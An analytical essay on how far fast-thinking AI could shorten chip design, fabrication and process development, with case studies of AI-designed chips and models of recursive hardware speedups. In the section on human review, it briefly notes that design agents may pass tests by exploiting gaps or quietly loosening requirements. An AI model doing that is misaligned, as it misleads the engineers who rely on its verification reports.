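Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to measure substitution at leading AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 and looked at how much more computing per employee the companies used as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r).

With total research computing as K, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which corresponds to an r of about 0.6 and puts no ceiling on what extra thinking could achieve. With large experiments as K, the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. Cunningham and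 colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the computers.

The value of a is also uncertain. If a company divides its budget sensibly, 1 − a is roughly computing's share of research spending. A participant in a discussion of *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research*, the forum version of Whitfill and Wu's work, cites a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024. That makes computing's share 59%, and at r = −0.2 the ceiling falls from 32 to 14. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, uses a share of two thirds and the formula for r =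 0. There is then no ceiling, but progress grows with the cube root of thinking, so a hundred times as much thinking speeds up progress only 4.6 times.

Forecasters on both sides allow for a wide range of outcomes. Epoch AI's essay predicts strong computing bottlenecks but gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year, which is within Forethought's range. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) assumes that automating more of the coding helps less and less as computing for experiments runs short. One of its makers thinks AIs might then move to research that needs less computing.

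### What carries over to chip design

These numbers describe AI companies and can't be applied directly to chip design, but some of the reasoning can. Simulations of a whole chip are like the large experiments in AI research. A faster computer can run more simulations of an old chip, but engineers also use it to design bigger chips, so the number of whole-chip simulations they can run may not rise.

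Replacing runs with thinking should be easier in one respect in chip design than in AI research, because the rules that determine what RTL code does are exact, so an AI can sometimes prove that a circuit is correct. AI researchers have no similar way to prove that a new training method will work on a large model. But a chip company that misses a fault may need a respin, while an AI company can usually retrain or replace a disappointing model.

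The value of r therefore probably differs between stages of a chip project. When a designer is choosing between architectures, a rough prediction is often good enough, so a lot of thinking can replace much of the simulation. In the final checks before tape-out, simulation is meant to catch mistakes in the thinking, so Amdahl's law is closer to the truth.

### Runs that thinking cannot replace

Predictors also run on computers, so at a k of one million even a one-second prediction would feel like 11.6 days to the AI. Predictors must also be trained on simulation results. A thousand four-hour simulations can run in parallel on a thousand cores, but they still take four hours.

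In principle, an AI could work through the simulator's calculations itself instead of running the simulator. Forethought mentions this possibility for AI experiments, though only as a toy example. In a typical clock cycle of the XiangShan processor, about 286,000 nodes are active. At one token per node, a language model that writes 50 tokens a second would need more than an hour and a half for each cycle, while Verilator simulates 900 cycles a second. An AI would save time by thinking only if it found a shortcut, such as a proof or a simpler model of the circuit.

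Where mistakes are expensive, someone also has to check the shortcut. Suppose that in the 24-month project, one of the 7.2 months of waiting is for final checks that the company won't skip. An AI with a k of 100 does the thinking in about five days. If it avoids 90% of the other waiting, the project takes 1.8 months, about 13 times faster than with human engineers. If it avoids all of the other waiting, the project takes about 1.2 months, about 21 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking could not make the project more than 24 times faster, because the final checks would still take a month.

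A company in a hurry might consider skipping the final checks as well. If a respin took six months, a month of checks would save time on average only if it lowered the chance of a respin by more than 17 percentage points. An AI with very reliable proofs and predictions might find that some checks no longer meet that standard, but it would first need a record of finished chips to show how reliable its predictions were.

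## What AI agents have done to chip design times

AI agents have helped engineers design at least one leading chip, and they have designed several smaller ones with little human help. An agent here is a language model that runs the design tools, reads their output and decides what to do next. Several companies report that agents finish in days or weeks what would take a human team months. Most of these companies sell design services or software, and they start timing at different points. Their figures mean little unless the reader also knows when timing started, what work people did and whether anyone has manufactured the chip.

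AI was doing single steps of chip design long before this. Google's AlphaChip learned to arrange a chip's large blocks, which is part of floorplanning. Sequoia's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* reports that AlphaChip helped shape four generations of the TPU, Google's AI processor, although its layouts looked so unusual that people first wanted to reject them. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, which AlphaChip's creators founded. Even if floorplanning had been instant, a chip team would still have had most of its verification, wiring and timing work to do.

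### Jalapeño: nine months from first code to tape-out

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, because it is a large commercial design and working samples exist. The chip runs AI models that have already been trained, which is called inference. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the project had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development cycle ever for a custom chip of this class. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, says 18 months to two years is normal. By that standard, Jalapeño was developed 2 to 2.7 times as fast.

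The nine months leave out the work done before the initial RTL, which is where ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's conference talk, starts the count. The report dates the architecture concept to late 2024. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) puts the tape-out in November 2025, about 16 months after OpenAI began hiring the team. The chip therefore took about a year from concept to tape-out.

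People led the project throughout, and AI worked on parts of it. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI helped explore different implementations, shortened the design, measurement and verification loops, and improved the arithmetic circuits. Shan and colleagues, citing OpenAI, report that the matrix-multiplying units became 10% smaller and another set of arithmetic units 8% smaller. ServeTheHome adds that the team made major changes up to the day it froze the RTL. Chip teams normally avoid late changes because they have to verify each one, so OpenAI's verification loop had probably become quite short.

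The short design time doesn't seem to have made Jalapeño a poor chip. Shan and colleagues watched it run a standard benchmark in OpenAI's laboratory, where it did more work per watt than any Nvidia, AMD or Google chip they had been able to test. Most of those chips are from an older generation, but Jalapeño also compared well with early results from Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin.

We don't know how much of the time saved was due to AI. OpenAI also credits close cooperation between its software and hardware engineers, and the experience of Broadcom, the chip company that turned the design into a physical layout. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, an analyst's note, argues that few other companies could do the same, because Broadcom had spent a decade developing the packaging and networking technology that such a chip needs. It suggests watching whether OpenAI develops its second chip even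 faster. That would be a better test of the AI's contribution, although the team would also benefit from what it learned on the first chip.

Amdahl's law gives a rough upper limit on the waiting share. If the waiting time stayed the same, a project that went S times faster would originally have spent at most 1/S of its time waiting. If Jalapeño would otherwise have taken 18 months, waiting was at most 50% of that time. If it would have taken 24 months, the limit is 37.5%. The 30% guess from 2012 is below both limits. The true share could be much lower, since people still did much of the thinking at human speed. It could also be higher if OpenAI and Broadcom used more computers than a normal project would.

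### One person, five weeks

A much smaller chip took far less human work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a group of AI agents from empty code repositories to tape-out in five weeks. The design went onto a community shuttle, a manufacturing run that many small projects share to split the cost.

The project's main aim was proof, so each layer, from the application down to the silicon, came with a formal check of a stated strength. The paper's baseline is earlier verified systems, such as the operating-system core seL4, which took expert teams years. The comparison is loose because the systems differ in size and purpose. The five weeks also cover only the building and proving, not the theory behind the design, whose central theorem dates from 1990.

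### Redwood: under two weeks, on an FPGA

Two human architects wrote a high-level specification for Redwood, an AI accelerator for robots and drones from the start-up Architect Labs. According to *Redwood* (2026), the company's AI system then produced everything else in under two weeks, including the RTL, test programs, formal proofs and software. When the architects changed the specification, the system verified the new version and loaded it onto hardware in less than 48 hours. At that rate, a team could try seven successive changes in two weeks.

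Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, explains that Redwood runs on an AMD FPGA at 250 MHz and that the comparison with Nvidia's product is partly a projection. Architect Labs measured the Nvidia module but estimated how Redwood would perform if Samsung manufactured it. The FPGA version runs language models with billions of parameters, so the design works. One of those models, running on Redwood, helped design the next version.

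The tests reached 95% coverage on every block, meaning they exercised 95% of the behaviour on the engineers' list. This is a good result for two weeks, but Wong and colleagues warn that the last tenth of the cases can take weeks. For a chip that will be manufactured, covering the remaining 5% might take longer than the rest of the project did.

The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M* describes the company as a challenger to Broadcom and Marvell in custom chips, so Architect Labs has an interest in reporting a short design time.

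### Verkor: 12 hours and 80 hours

Verkor, the start-up behind the agent Design Conductor, has published more detail about its agent's work than Architect Labs has, but has not had any of the designs manufactured. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave the agent a 219-word list of requirements for VerCore, a simple RISC-V processor, along with manuals and a reference simulator. Twelve hours later, the agent had produced several versions, each with a finished layout. The best would run at 1.48 GHz by the layout tools' estimate, short of the 1.6 GHz target. Its benchmark score was similar to that of a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011.

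The run lasted 12 hours because the researchers stopped the agent once it had used a certain number of tokens. The agent can keep improving a design indefinitely, so the 12 hours don't measure how long the job takes. The task was also favourable, because this type of processor is a textbook design and language models have probably seen many examples in training.

VerCore was also tiny, covering 0.0028 square millimetres without its memory. Jalapeño's main die has almost 300,000 times that area, at roughly 800 square millimetres, which is about the most a factory can print in one piece. Zhou and colleagues needed 18.3 minutes to take a processor comparable to VerCore from RTL to layout, so 12 hours would have been enough for 39 such runs in sequence. A single run on a block with several million cells would have taken days.

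The second version of the agent took on a harder job, designing an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method Google announced in March 2026 for compressing the data that a language model stores about the text so far. About six weeks after the announcement, Krishna and colleagues reported that the agent had completed the design in 80 hours, starting from the published method, an existing software version and roughly a page of instructions. The agent chose the architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, and completed place and route for an FPGA at 125 MHz. The design, called VerTQ, has 5,129 arithmetic units. Its system tests were run in simulation.

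Verkor compares its agent with the 18 to 36 months that a leading chip takes, but VerTQ is one block that would sit inside a larger chip. Elsewhere the company says its agent's projects would take a human team months. Nobody has timed a human team on the same task, but if VerTQ would have taken three months, the agent was about 27 times faster in calendar time.

### Frostbite: a processor that exists only in simulation

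In November 2026, Architect Labs presented Frostbite, a general-purpose processor with a new instruction set. People chose the programs it should run well, and AI agents did the rest. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that Frostbite achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core, or 3.83 times on the 15 test programs the agents had not used for tuning. These figures come from simulating a 7-nanometre design. Architect Labs says legal reasons prevent it from naming the conventional core.

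The project is more useful as evidence of how agents deal with slow simulation, since ITHome's *美国初创企业公布 AI 自研 CPU 架构 Frostbite，能效是传统处理器的 4.59 倍*, a Chinese news report, gives no total design time. Before writing any RTL, the agents built a software model of the whole chip that runs about 200 times faster than RTL simulation, so a test that would take four hours in RTL takes 72 seconds. At a k of 100, the AI would experience a wait of two hours instead of more than two weeks.

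At first, the model's power estimates were off by as much as 250%, and the agents had to correct it repeatedly against measurements from real circuit designs before the error fell below 5%. After that, they tried 58 improvements and kept 37. Any that passed the quick test still had to go through circuit design and a power measurement, so the model let the agents skip these slow steps for bad ideas but did not replace them.

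Some problems appeared only after the slow steps had run. The estimated clock speed was 800 MHz after early synthesis, but the final layout reached only 500 MHz. The agents had also started from a 141-page design document, which Architect Labs deleted after the first RTL existed because many of its numbers were far from physically possible.

### What fills the remaining hours

Once agents do most of the thinking, the remaining time should go to running tools, waiting for people and whatever thinking is left. Neither Verkor's two papers nor the published accounts of Jalapeño break down the hours this way. However, Verkor gives the relative run time and token cost of five designs, which allows a rough guess. A model produces no tokens while it waits for a tool, so a low token cost per hour may mean it spent much of the time waiting. The hours below are calculated from VerCore's 12 hours.

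| Design | Run time | Token cost (VerCore = 1) | Token cost per hour (VerCore = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore, with the older agent | 12 hours | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fast adder | 9 hours | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| New feature for a network switch | 3.6 hours | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Encryption core | 48 hours | 4 | 1.0 |
| VerTQ | 80 hours | 12 | 1.8 |

If the newer agent's thinking always cost the same per hour, and it never had to wait while designing the adder, it would have spent 36% of the VerTQ run waiting, and 64% of the run for the encryption core, which went through place and route for two technologies. The adder run must have included some waiting, which would raise both figures. But several agents can think at the same time, and their number may have differed between designs, so the true shares could be quite different.

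Today's agents may also need more runs than good engineers do. In the VerCore project, the agent fully wrote two ways of handling branches and took both through layout instead of estimating which would be better. Krishna and colleagues also saw it reason that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter critical path, which is wrong because the lines describe circuits that work at the same time. It noticed such mistakes only when it read the timing reports. An experienced designer would have avoided some of these runs by thinking. The extra runs add minutes on a tiny processor but could add weeks on a large block.

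The VerTQ project would have taken more than the reported 80 hours, or a lot more hardware, if the agent had waited for long tests to run. Verkor had too few simulation servers to test VerTQ on normal amounts of text, so the agent could run a complete language model only with a context of 64 tokens, or about 50 words. Krishna and colleagues say that an emulator or a server farm would allow tests with longer contexts, such as 32,000 tokens, where each new token would involve about 500 times as much stored data. A short test can miss a serious fault, as one did in Itoh and Kadomoto's experiment. VerTQ adds up results over the whole context, so small rounding errors could build up over thousands of tokens and never show in a test of 64.

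Agents can also save time by leaving no gaps between tool runs, even without faster thinking or faster tools. Futurum quotes Ho as saying his team starts hundreds of agents to work overnight on verification, timing and chip area. The agents read the logs, look for the cause of a failure, change the settings and run the tools again, so the tools don't stand idle until an engineer arrives in the morning. Much of the speedup so far may come from this, but it can't save any more time once the tools are running constantly.

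Agents improve their work fast when tests are quick. Once OpenAI had working Jalapeño chips, it could test new software on them at full speed. Shan and colleagues saw throughput at some settings more than double in under two weeks. OpenAI reports that AI-written versions of selected routines ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts. OpenAI has a simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5%, which lets the team reject weak ideas before trying them on real hardware.

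People are the other source of delay. Krishna and colleagues call human review the major bottleneck in using their agent, and the only remedy they have found is having designers think through the main constraints before the run starts. Suppose engineers need a week to review an 80-hour run before they can start the next. Each cycle then takes 10.3 days, about two thirds of it review. If the model's own thinking takes up half of the 80 hours, a model ten times as fast would shorten the cycle by 15%, to 8.8 days.

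Companies could have other agents do the reviewing, but they would need good reason to trust them. An agent may pass a test by exploiting a gap in it or by quietly loosening a requirement. Architect Labs tries to prevent this by having its agents write specifications in a formal language that a proof program can check. Someone still has to decide whether the specification describes the right thing.

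### From one fast loop to a whole project

Companies that sell design software often report the speedup of a single loop. Cadence says that one verification loop fell from five weeks to less than a day, making it at least 35 times faster. If a 24-month project contains one such loop, the company saves about 34 days and the project goes 5% faster. If loops like this take up half of the project, those 12 months shrink to ten days and the project goes 1.9 times as fast.

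The Cadence figure also suggests that very little of the original five weeks was unavoidable computing. If the new loop runs the same simulations on the same machines, they take at most a day, or 3% of the old loop, so the other 34 days must have gone to people writing tests, reading results and waiting for each other. A loop with days of simulation could not have shrunk this much without more or faster computers. Companies also prefer to publish the loops that shrank the most.

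Verkor's forecast for whole projects is less extreme. Krishna and colleagues expect teams with agents like theirs to tape out the most complex chips six times faster, in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. They mention Amdahl's law and conclude that an agent has to handle every step up to the finished layout. But such an agent would still have to wait for the tools. To make the 24-month project with a waiting share of 30% six times faster, an AI with a k of 100 would also have to cut the waiting from 7.2 months to about 3.8. More computers and fewer unnecessary runs could plausibly shorten the waiting that much. Jalapeño, the only large chip among these cases, still took nine months from first RTL to tape-out.

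## Manufacturing and testing the physical chip

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip reached tape-out in November 2025 after nine months of design, but getting from tape-out to first use was expected to take longer. By June 2026, OpenAI had samples running in its laboratory at the intended clock speed and power, and it planned to deploy the first chips by the end of the year, about 13 months after tape-out. Some of that time goes to software, circuit boards and servers. But a factory has to make the chip first, and a fast-thinking AI would have to wait for that too.

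### Masks and wafers

A chip factory builds a chip layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 30 centimetres across. For each layer, a machine called a scanner shines light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch material away or deposit new material, and the wafer goes back to the scanner for the next layer. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* counts more than 60 printed layers in the most advanced chips, each with its own mask. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a mask set for N2, TSMC's 2-nanometre process, at more than $30 million, or about half a million dollars per mask for a set of 60.

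Mask makers draw the pattern with electron beams. *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, a Semiconductor Engineering article written before 7-nanometre production began, reports that making and shipping a mask takes 7 to 13 days on average, depending on the process. Newer machines with many beams could write a mask in 10 hours instead of 30. Several machines can work on a set at once, and the factory can start when the first masks arrive, so this stage probably adds only a week or two.

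Processing the wafers takes much longer. Factories measure their speed in days per mask layer, so the total time is the number of layers times the days per layer. According to the same article, an average factory needs 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best need 0.8.

| Mask layers | At 0.8 days per layer | At 1 day | At 1.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (a 28-nanometre chip) | 36 days | 45 days | 68 days |
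| 60 (14 or 10 nanometres) | 48 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 80 (7 nanometres, as then expected) | 64 days | 80 days | 120 days |

The article predicted that a 5-nanometre chip would need 100 layers with the scanners of the time. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners have since kept the number down by printing in one pass some patterns that used to need several masks. Even so, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as the typical cycle time for a 2-nanometre process. An AI with a k of 100 would experience this as 33 years.

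### Packaging, first power-up and qualification

When the last layer is finished, the factory tests the chips on the wafer, saws them apart and sends the good ones for packaging. The package protects the chip and connects it to the circuit board. In an AI processor, it usually also holds stacks of memory. Packaging and testing typically add several weeks.

Engineers then switch on the first chips. They check the power supply and clocks, run small programs, and work up to an operating system and real applications. Tests run much faster than in simulation. Simulating one second of the XiangShan processor's operation would take 39 days, while a real chip takes one second. But finding the cause of a fault is harder than in simulation, because engineers can't see most of the signals inside the chip. A fast-thinking AI should do well at this stage, since results arrive quickly and interpreting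 them takes a lot of thought.

Qualification, which checks that the chips will last for years, is a different matter. A common test runs a sample of chips for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at 125 °C. Heat speeds up many kinds of wear by a factor of roughly

exp[(E/B) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where T₁ and T₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvin, B is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy barrier that the wear process has to overcome. With a normal temperature of 55 °C and a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, the factor is 78, so the six weeks stand for almost nine years of use. A hotter test would be shorter, but at some point the heat causes failures that would never occur in normal use. Testing more chips makes the result more reliable but doesn't make slow wear appear any sooner.

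Some products have to meet stricter standards. TSMC reports that one of its magnetic memory technologies qualified in 2025 for use in cars, with fewer than one chip in a million failing after a million cycles.

### The price of a respin

Few chips work well enough the first time to go straight into production. Harry Foster, who runs the Siemens EDA survey, told Semiconductor Engineering for its article *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that the success rate had historically been around 30%, then fell to 24%, and then to 14% in the 2024 survey. In 2026 it was 5%.

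The long decline may look steeper than it was. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that recruitment for the survey changed in 2024, so only the last two figures are directly comparable. The 2026 survey had 320 participants who worked on manufactured chips, and 5% of them is only 16 people. Many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are unusually complex. But even if the true rate were three times as high, a company would still have to expect a respin.

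A respin repeats most of the manufacturing cycle. If new masks take 10 days, the wafers 120, and packaging, testing and diagnosis another 50, the respin adds 180 days. For a human team that spends 24 months on design and six on the first round of manufacture, this would lengthen the project by 20%. For an AI with a k of 100 that finishes the design in 7.4 months, the same delay would lengthen the project by 45%.

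Designers simulate so much before tape-out to reduce the risk of such a delay and to save money. At the N2 price, lowering the chance of a respin by one percentage point saves about $300,000 in expected mask costs, not counting lost sales.

Some respins are shorter. If rewiring can fix a fault, the company may need new masks only for the metal layers, and it can use wafers it held back after finishing the transistors. If the metal layers account for half of the processing time, the factory needs 60 days instead of 120.

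A fast thinker could avoid some respins through proofs and more thorough tests, since Siemens EDA finds that logic errors are still a major cause. But firmware, power, clocking and timing problems also contribute. According to Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a product can fail when everything runs together under real conditions, even if every block is correct, the formal proofs pass and the software starts in an emulator. To prevent such failures, an AI would have to model the whole system, including its software and power supply, which takes a lot of computing as well as thought.

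There is no good evidence yet that AI reduces respins. Verification teams already use it to write tests and find bugs, but the success rate fell between 2024 and 2026. Chips became more complex at the same time, so the rate might have fallen further without AI.

### New transistors need experiments on wafers

Process development depends even more on the factory. Intel needed 20,000 processor cores for a day to simulate the current through one tiny transistor. Such a simulation can't predict whether a particular machine will etch billions of them evenly or whether dust will get into the factory.

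Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to manufacture 2-nanometre chips, shows that working memory can take much longer to make than a working transistor. According to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025), the first wafers entered its factory on 16 June 2025, and within 24 days, by 10 July, it had measurements from working transistors. Sixteen months later, the company still had no working SRAM, the fast memory built into nearly every processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. Rapidus had planned to demonstrate it by the summer of 2026.

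Nobody outside Rapidus knows the cause. In a 2-nanometre transistor, current flows through a stack of several thin silicon sheets. The factory builds the sheets with layers of another material between them, then etches those layers away. Too little etching leaves some of that material behind, while too much thins the sheets. EUV light also causes random defects, and Rapidus is reportedly having problems with dust in its cleanroom.

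Making a working memory requires far greater reliability than making a single working test transistor. TSMC tracks its progress with a 256-megabit test memory, which has six transistors per bit, or about 1.6 billion in total. If faults are random and there are no spare cells, half of the memories will work when one transistor in 2.3 billion is faulty. For 90% to work, the fault rate must fall to one in 15 billion. Engineers can't measure rates this low without making and testing billions of transistors.

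More than 50% of TSMC's N2 test memories worked in April 2023, more than 80% in April 2024 and more than 90% in May 2025. Jacobs reports in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* that volume production began in the last quarter of 2025. Only about six full runs of 120 days could fit one after another in the 25 months between the 50% and 90% results. TSMC surely ran many batches at once and tested parts of the process separately, so it learned more often than that. But if improving the process required six full runs in sequence, instant thinking between them would not have shortened the 25 months by much.

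New processes can also depend on new machines, which take even longer to develop. According to ASML's *Making EUV*, work on the company's EUV scanners began in 1997 and the first system shipped in 2010. Customers needed another nine years to release products made with the technology, partly because the early machines were too slow to be affordable. Much of those 22 years was engineering thought, which an AI could shorten, but the engineers also had to build and test machines, and chipmakers had to learn to use them. Even when the design is finished, a machine arrives more than a year after it is ordered, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. ASML hopes to reduce that time, partly by testing less.

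Even when the factory works, customers may need changes. According to the Chinese-language news report *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年* from 世界新聞網, Rapidus has postponed full production of its high-performance AI chips to fiscal 2028 or later. It had to improve the process design kit to meet AI customers' requirements. Updating the kit is partly thinking work, but the kit's numbers have to match what the factory can make.

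### More experiments per run

If each run takes months, engineers can try to learn more from it. A wafer has room for thousands of small test circuits with different transistor shapes, and the scanner can expose different parts of the wafer with different amounts of light. Temperatures and etching times usually apply to a whole wafer, but a batch normally contains 25 wafers, so engineers can vary these settings from one wafer to another. Two settings for each of four process steps make 16 combinations. Testing them one after another, at 120 days each, would take more than five years, but one batch can cover them all in four months.

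Some machines treat many wafers together, which makes it harder to vary the settings. Rapidus (2025) therefore processes every wafer individually. Engineers can change the treatment of one wafer, inspect it, and apply the change to later wafers if it works.

Human engineers already combine experiments in these ways, so an AI would gain only if it did this better. With years of subjective time between results, it could choose each experiment carefully and use every measurement to improve its simulator. It might then need three full runs where people need six. Nobody has shown how large this reduction would be, and problems like dust are hard to predict even with a lot of earlier data.

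### Using an FPGA instead

An AI can avoid manufacturing a chip if an FPGA is good enough for the job. It can then correct a fault in hours or days without new masks, but the FPGA will be slower and less efficient than a custom chip. Krishna and colleagues' agent designed an encryption core for both kinds of hardware. The core reached 1 GHz and just over 100 gigabits per second on a small FPGA. The version for a 7-nanometre chip, which exists only as a layout, should reach 3.2 GHz and more than 400 gigabits per second. The difference is larger for bigger designs. VerTQ occupies three of the four pieces of silicon in a large FPGA, but would take up only an estimated 5.7 square millimetres of a 16-nanometre chip.

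FPGAs therefore suit robots, network equipment and products that sell in small numbers, but not a data centre full of AI processors. They can't be used to test a new transistor, and FPGA designs still need careful verification, since Siemens EDA reports that more bugs are now reaching finished FPGA products.

### Shorter queues in the factory

Wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting for machines, as both Semiconductor Engineering and EmbeddedRelated point out. A rule called Little's law relates the wait to the amount of unfinished work:

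time in the factory = batches in the factory / batches started per month

A factory that starts 4,000 batches a month and has 12,000 in progress takes three months to finish each one. If it could maintain the same output with 6,000 in progress, each would take six weeks.

Shortening the waits between steps is difficult because the machines are expensive and their owners want to keep them busy. In the simplest queue model, with one machine and work arriving at random, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the processing time, where u is the fraction of time the machine is busy. At 50% the wait equals the processing time, and at 90% it is nine times as long. Real factories do better because they have several machines of each type and use software to schedule the work. A reader commented under the Semiconductor Engineering article that factories often aim for two to three times the theoretical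 minimum time. If that holds for a 120-day process, perfect scheduling could cut it to 40 to 60 days, but no further.

Rapidus promises 50 days for normal orders and 15 for urgent ones, according to van Gerven, but these figures are targets until it makes chips in volume. It relies on single-wafer processing, which removes the wait for a batch to fill or finish. Ishimaru, of Rapidus, has presented simulations in which this cut the time by 40 to 60%. But Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* warns that some machines handle fewer wafers this way, which raises costs and could lengthen production.

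Better organisation also saves time at TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that closer cooperation between researchers and factories let the company transfer N2 from one factory to another 20% faster than it had transferred N3, its previous process. A fast-thinking AI could probably find more ways to save time like this.

A company can also pay extra to have its chips made sooner. Zuhair's *TSMC's Chip Demand Is So Gigantic That Customers Are Willing to Pay* cites a JPMorgan analysis that puts the extra charge at up to 100%. This would suit an AI developer that needs a few test chips quickly, but it can't work for everyone because each urgent batch delays the others. Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* describes a production line with little spare capacity.

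## From faster designs to faster generations of chips

Engineers use the latest chips to design the next ones, so a better chip shortens some of the work on its successor. If the designers are AI systems, a better chip may also make them think faster. Each generation could then take less time than the one before, and a modest speedup of one project could grow into a large one over ten generations. The size of the overall speedup depends on which parts of the work the new chips shorten.

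### Researchers who run on the chips they make

Yudkowsky described the extreme case in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, his essay of 2008. He imagined that chip researchers were uploads, human minds copied into software, and that they ran on the chips their own factories produced. He began with ordinary human researchers, for whom computer speed s grows exponentially with clock time t:

s = e^t

If speed doubles every 18 months, one unit of t is about 26 months. Yudkowsky then supposed that progress depends on how much time the researchers experience, and not on the calendar. If y is their subjective time, computer speed is e^y. Because the researchers run on these computers, e^y is also the rate at which their subjective time passes:

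dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where the constant C depends on the starting point. Computer speed is then 1/(C − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches C. If the speed starts at 1, C is one unit, or 26 months.

The same idea is easier to follow in steps. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so their next 18 subjective months take nine months by the clock, and the 18 after that take four and a half. The periods keep halving and add up to 36 months, at which point the speed would be infinite. The equation reaches infinite speed sooner because its researchers speed up continuously rather than only after each doubling is complete.

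The idea predates Yudkowsky. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, whose 1985 version started with a doubling time of two years and therefore reached infinity after four years.

Yudkowsky made several strong assumptions. He assumed that the researchers run on the chips, and that everyone else does too, including the customers who buy the chips and the investors who pay for the factories. Robots improve at the same pace, so the researchers' hands and sensors are as fast as their minds. He also assumed that chips have not yet reached any physical limit, and that brains do many things at once, so a chip with more parallel circuits still makes each researcher faster. Yudkowsky wanted a simple example of a strong feedback loop, and he wrote that the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic" and left out the more important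 possibility of minds that are smarter and not just faster.

For chipmaking, the assumption about hands and sensors matters most. It implies that a factory needing 120 days to process a wafer would need 60 days after one doubling and less than two days after six. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the assumption might be wrong. If hands and sensors were the limit, he wrote, the equation should use the rate at which they improve instead of the rate for chips.

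If the assumptions held, even a long technical obstacle would cause little delay. Yudkowsky supposed that Moore's law would stall in 2020 and that researchers would need ten years to restart it. By 2020, the uploads' speed would have doubled eight times since 2008. They would think 256 times as fast, so ten years of their research would take two weeks.

### Two estimates for Intel

Yudkowsky proposed testing whether a feedback loop is strong by making one sudden change and seeing how the pace of progress responds. If the uploads received chips from six doublings in the future, they would do everything 64 times faster. He expected computers from ten years ahead to save Intel's human engineers only about one month in 18. He thought a prediction that chips would double every 1.8 months would be very inaccurate.

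Jed Harris, the former Intel employee who replied to the essay, treated design and manufacturing separately. He was moderately sure that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster, if the designers and the acceptable number of bugs stayed the same. He assumed no change in process development. He called this assumption very conservative, but much of that work is physical experiments, which better computers wouldn't speed up.

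Harris pointed out that this combination would be odd. The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so Intel could redesign much the same chip hundreds of times as often, which makes little business sense. He expected the company to use the extra computing for riskier designs, such as chips without a central clock or circuits that use values other than 0 and 1. With much less computing, the company would have to design very cautiously, with wide safety margins.

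Both estimates are probably wrong, because Amdahl's law applies to faster computers as well as to faster thinkers. If waiting for computers takes up 30% of an 18-month design cycle, computers that are 100 times faster would cut the cycle to 12.7 months. That is a much bigger change than Yudkowsky expected, but far smaller than Harris's hundreds. Such computers would make a cycle even 50 times faster only if waiting took up 99% of it.

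Harris's account of past design cycles is more useful than his estimate, because he had seen them himself. They had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex and much faster. Engineers had used each new generation of computers to simulate a bigger chip in the same time rather than to finish sooner.

He also gave an example of better tools helping process development. An engineer who later worked for him had found a way to watch a running chip with a scanning electron microscope, which works because the charges in the chip disturb the microscope's beam. The engineer used this tool to find the cause of serious manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to diagnose. Harris thought such work often goes only as fast as people can try out and change their tools. A fast-thinking AI could speed up that part, though it would still need chips to examine.

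### Is the feedback already in the trend?

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, returned to the series of 18, 9 and 4.5 months. He still didn't offer it as a forecast, but he defended the reasoning. He argued that chips improve because engineers work on them, not because 18 months have passed, so faster engineers should produce faster progress.

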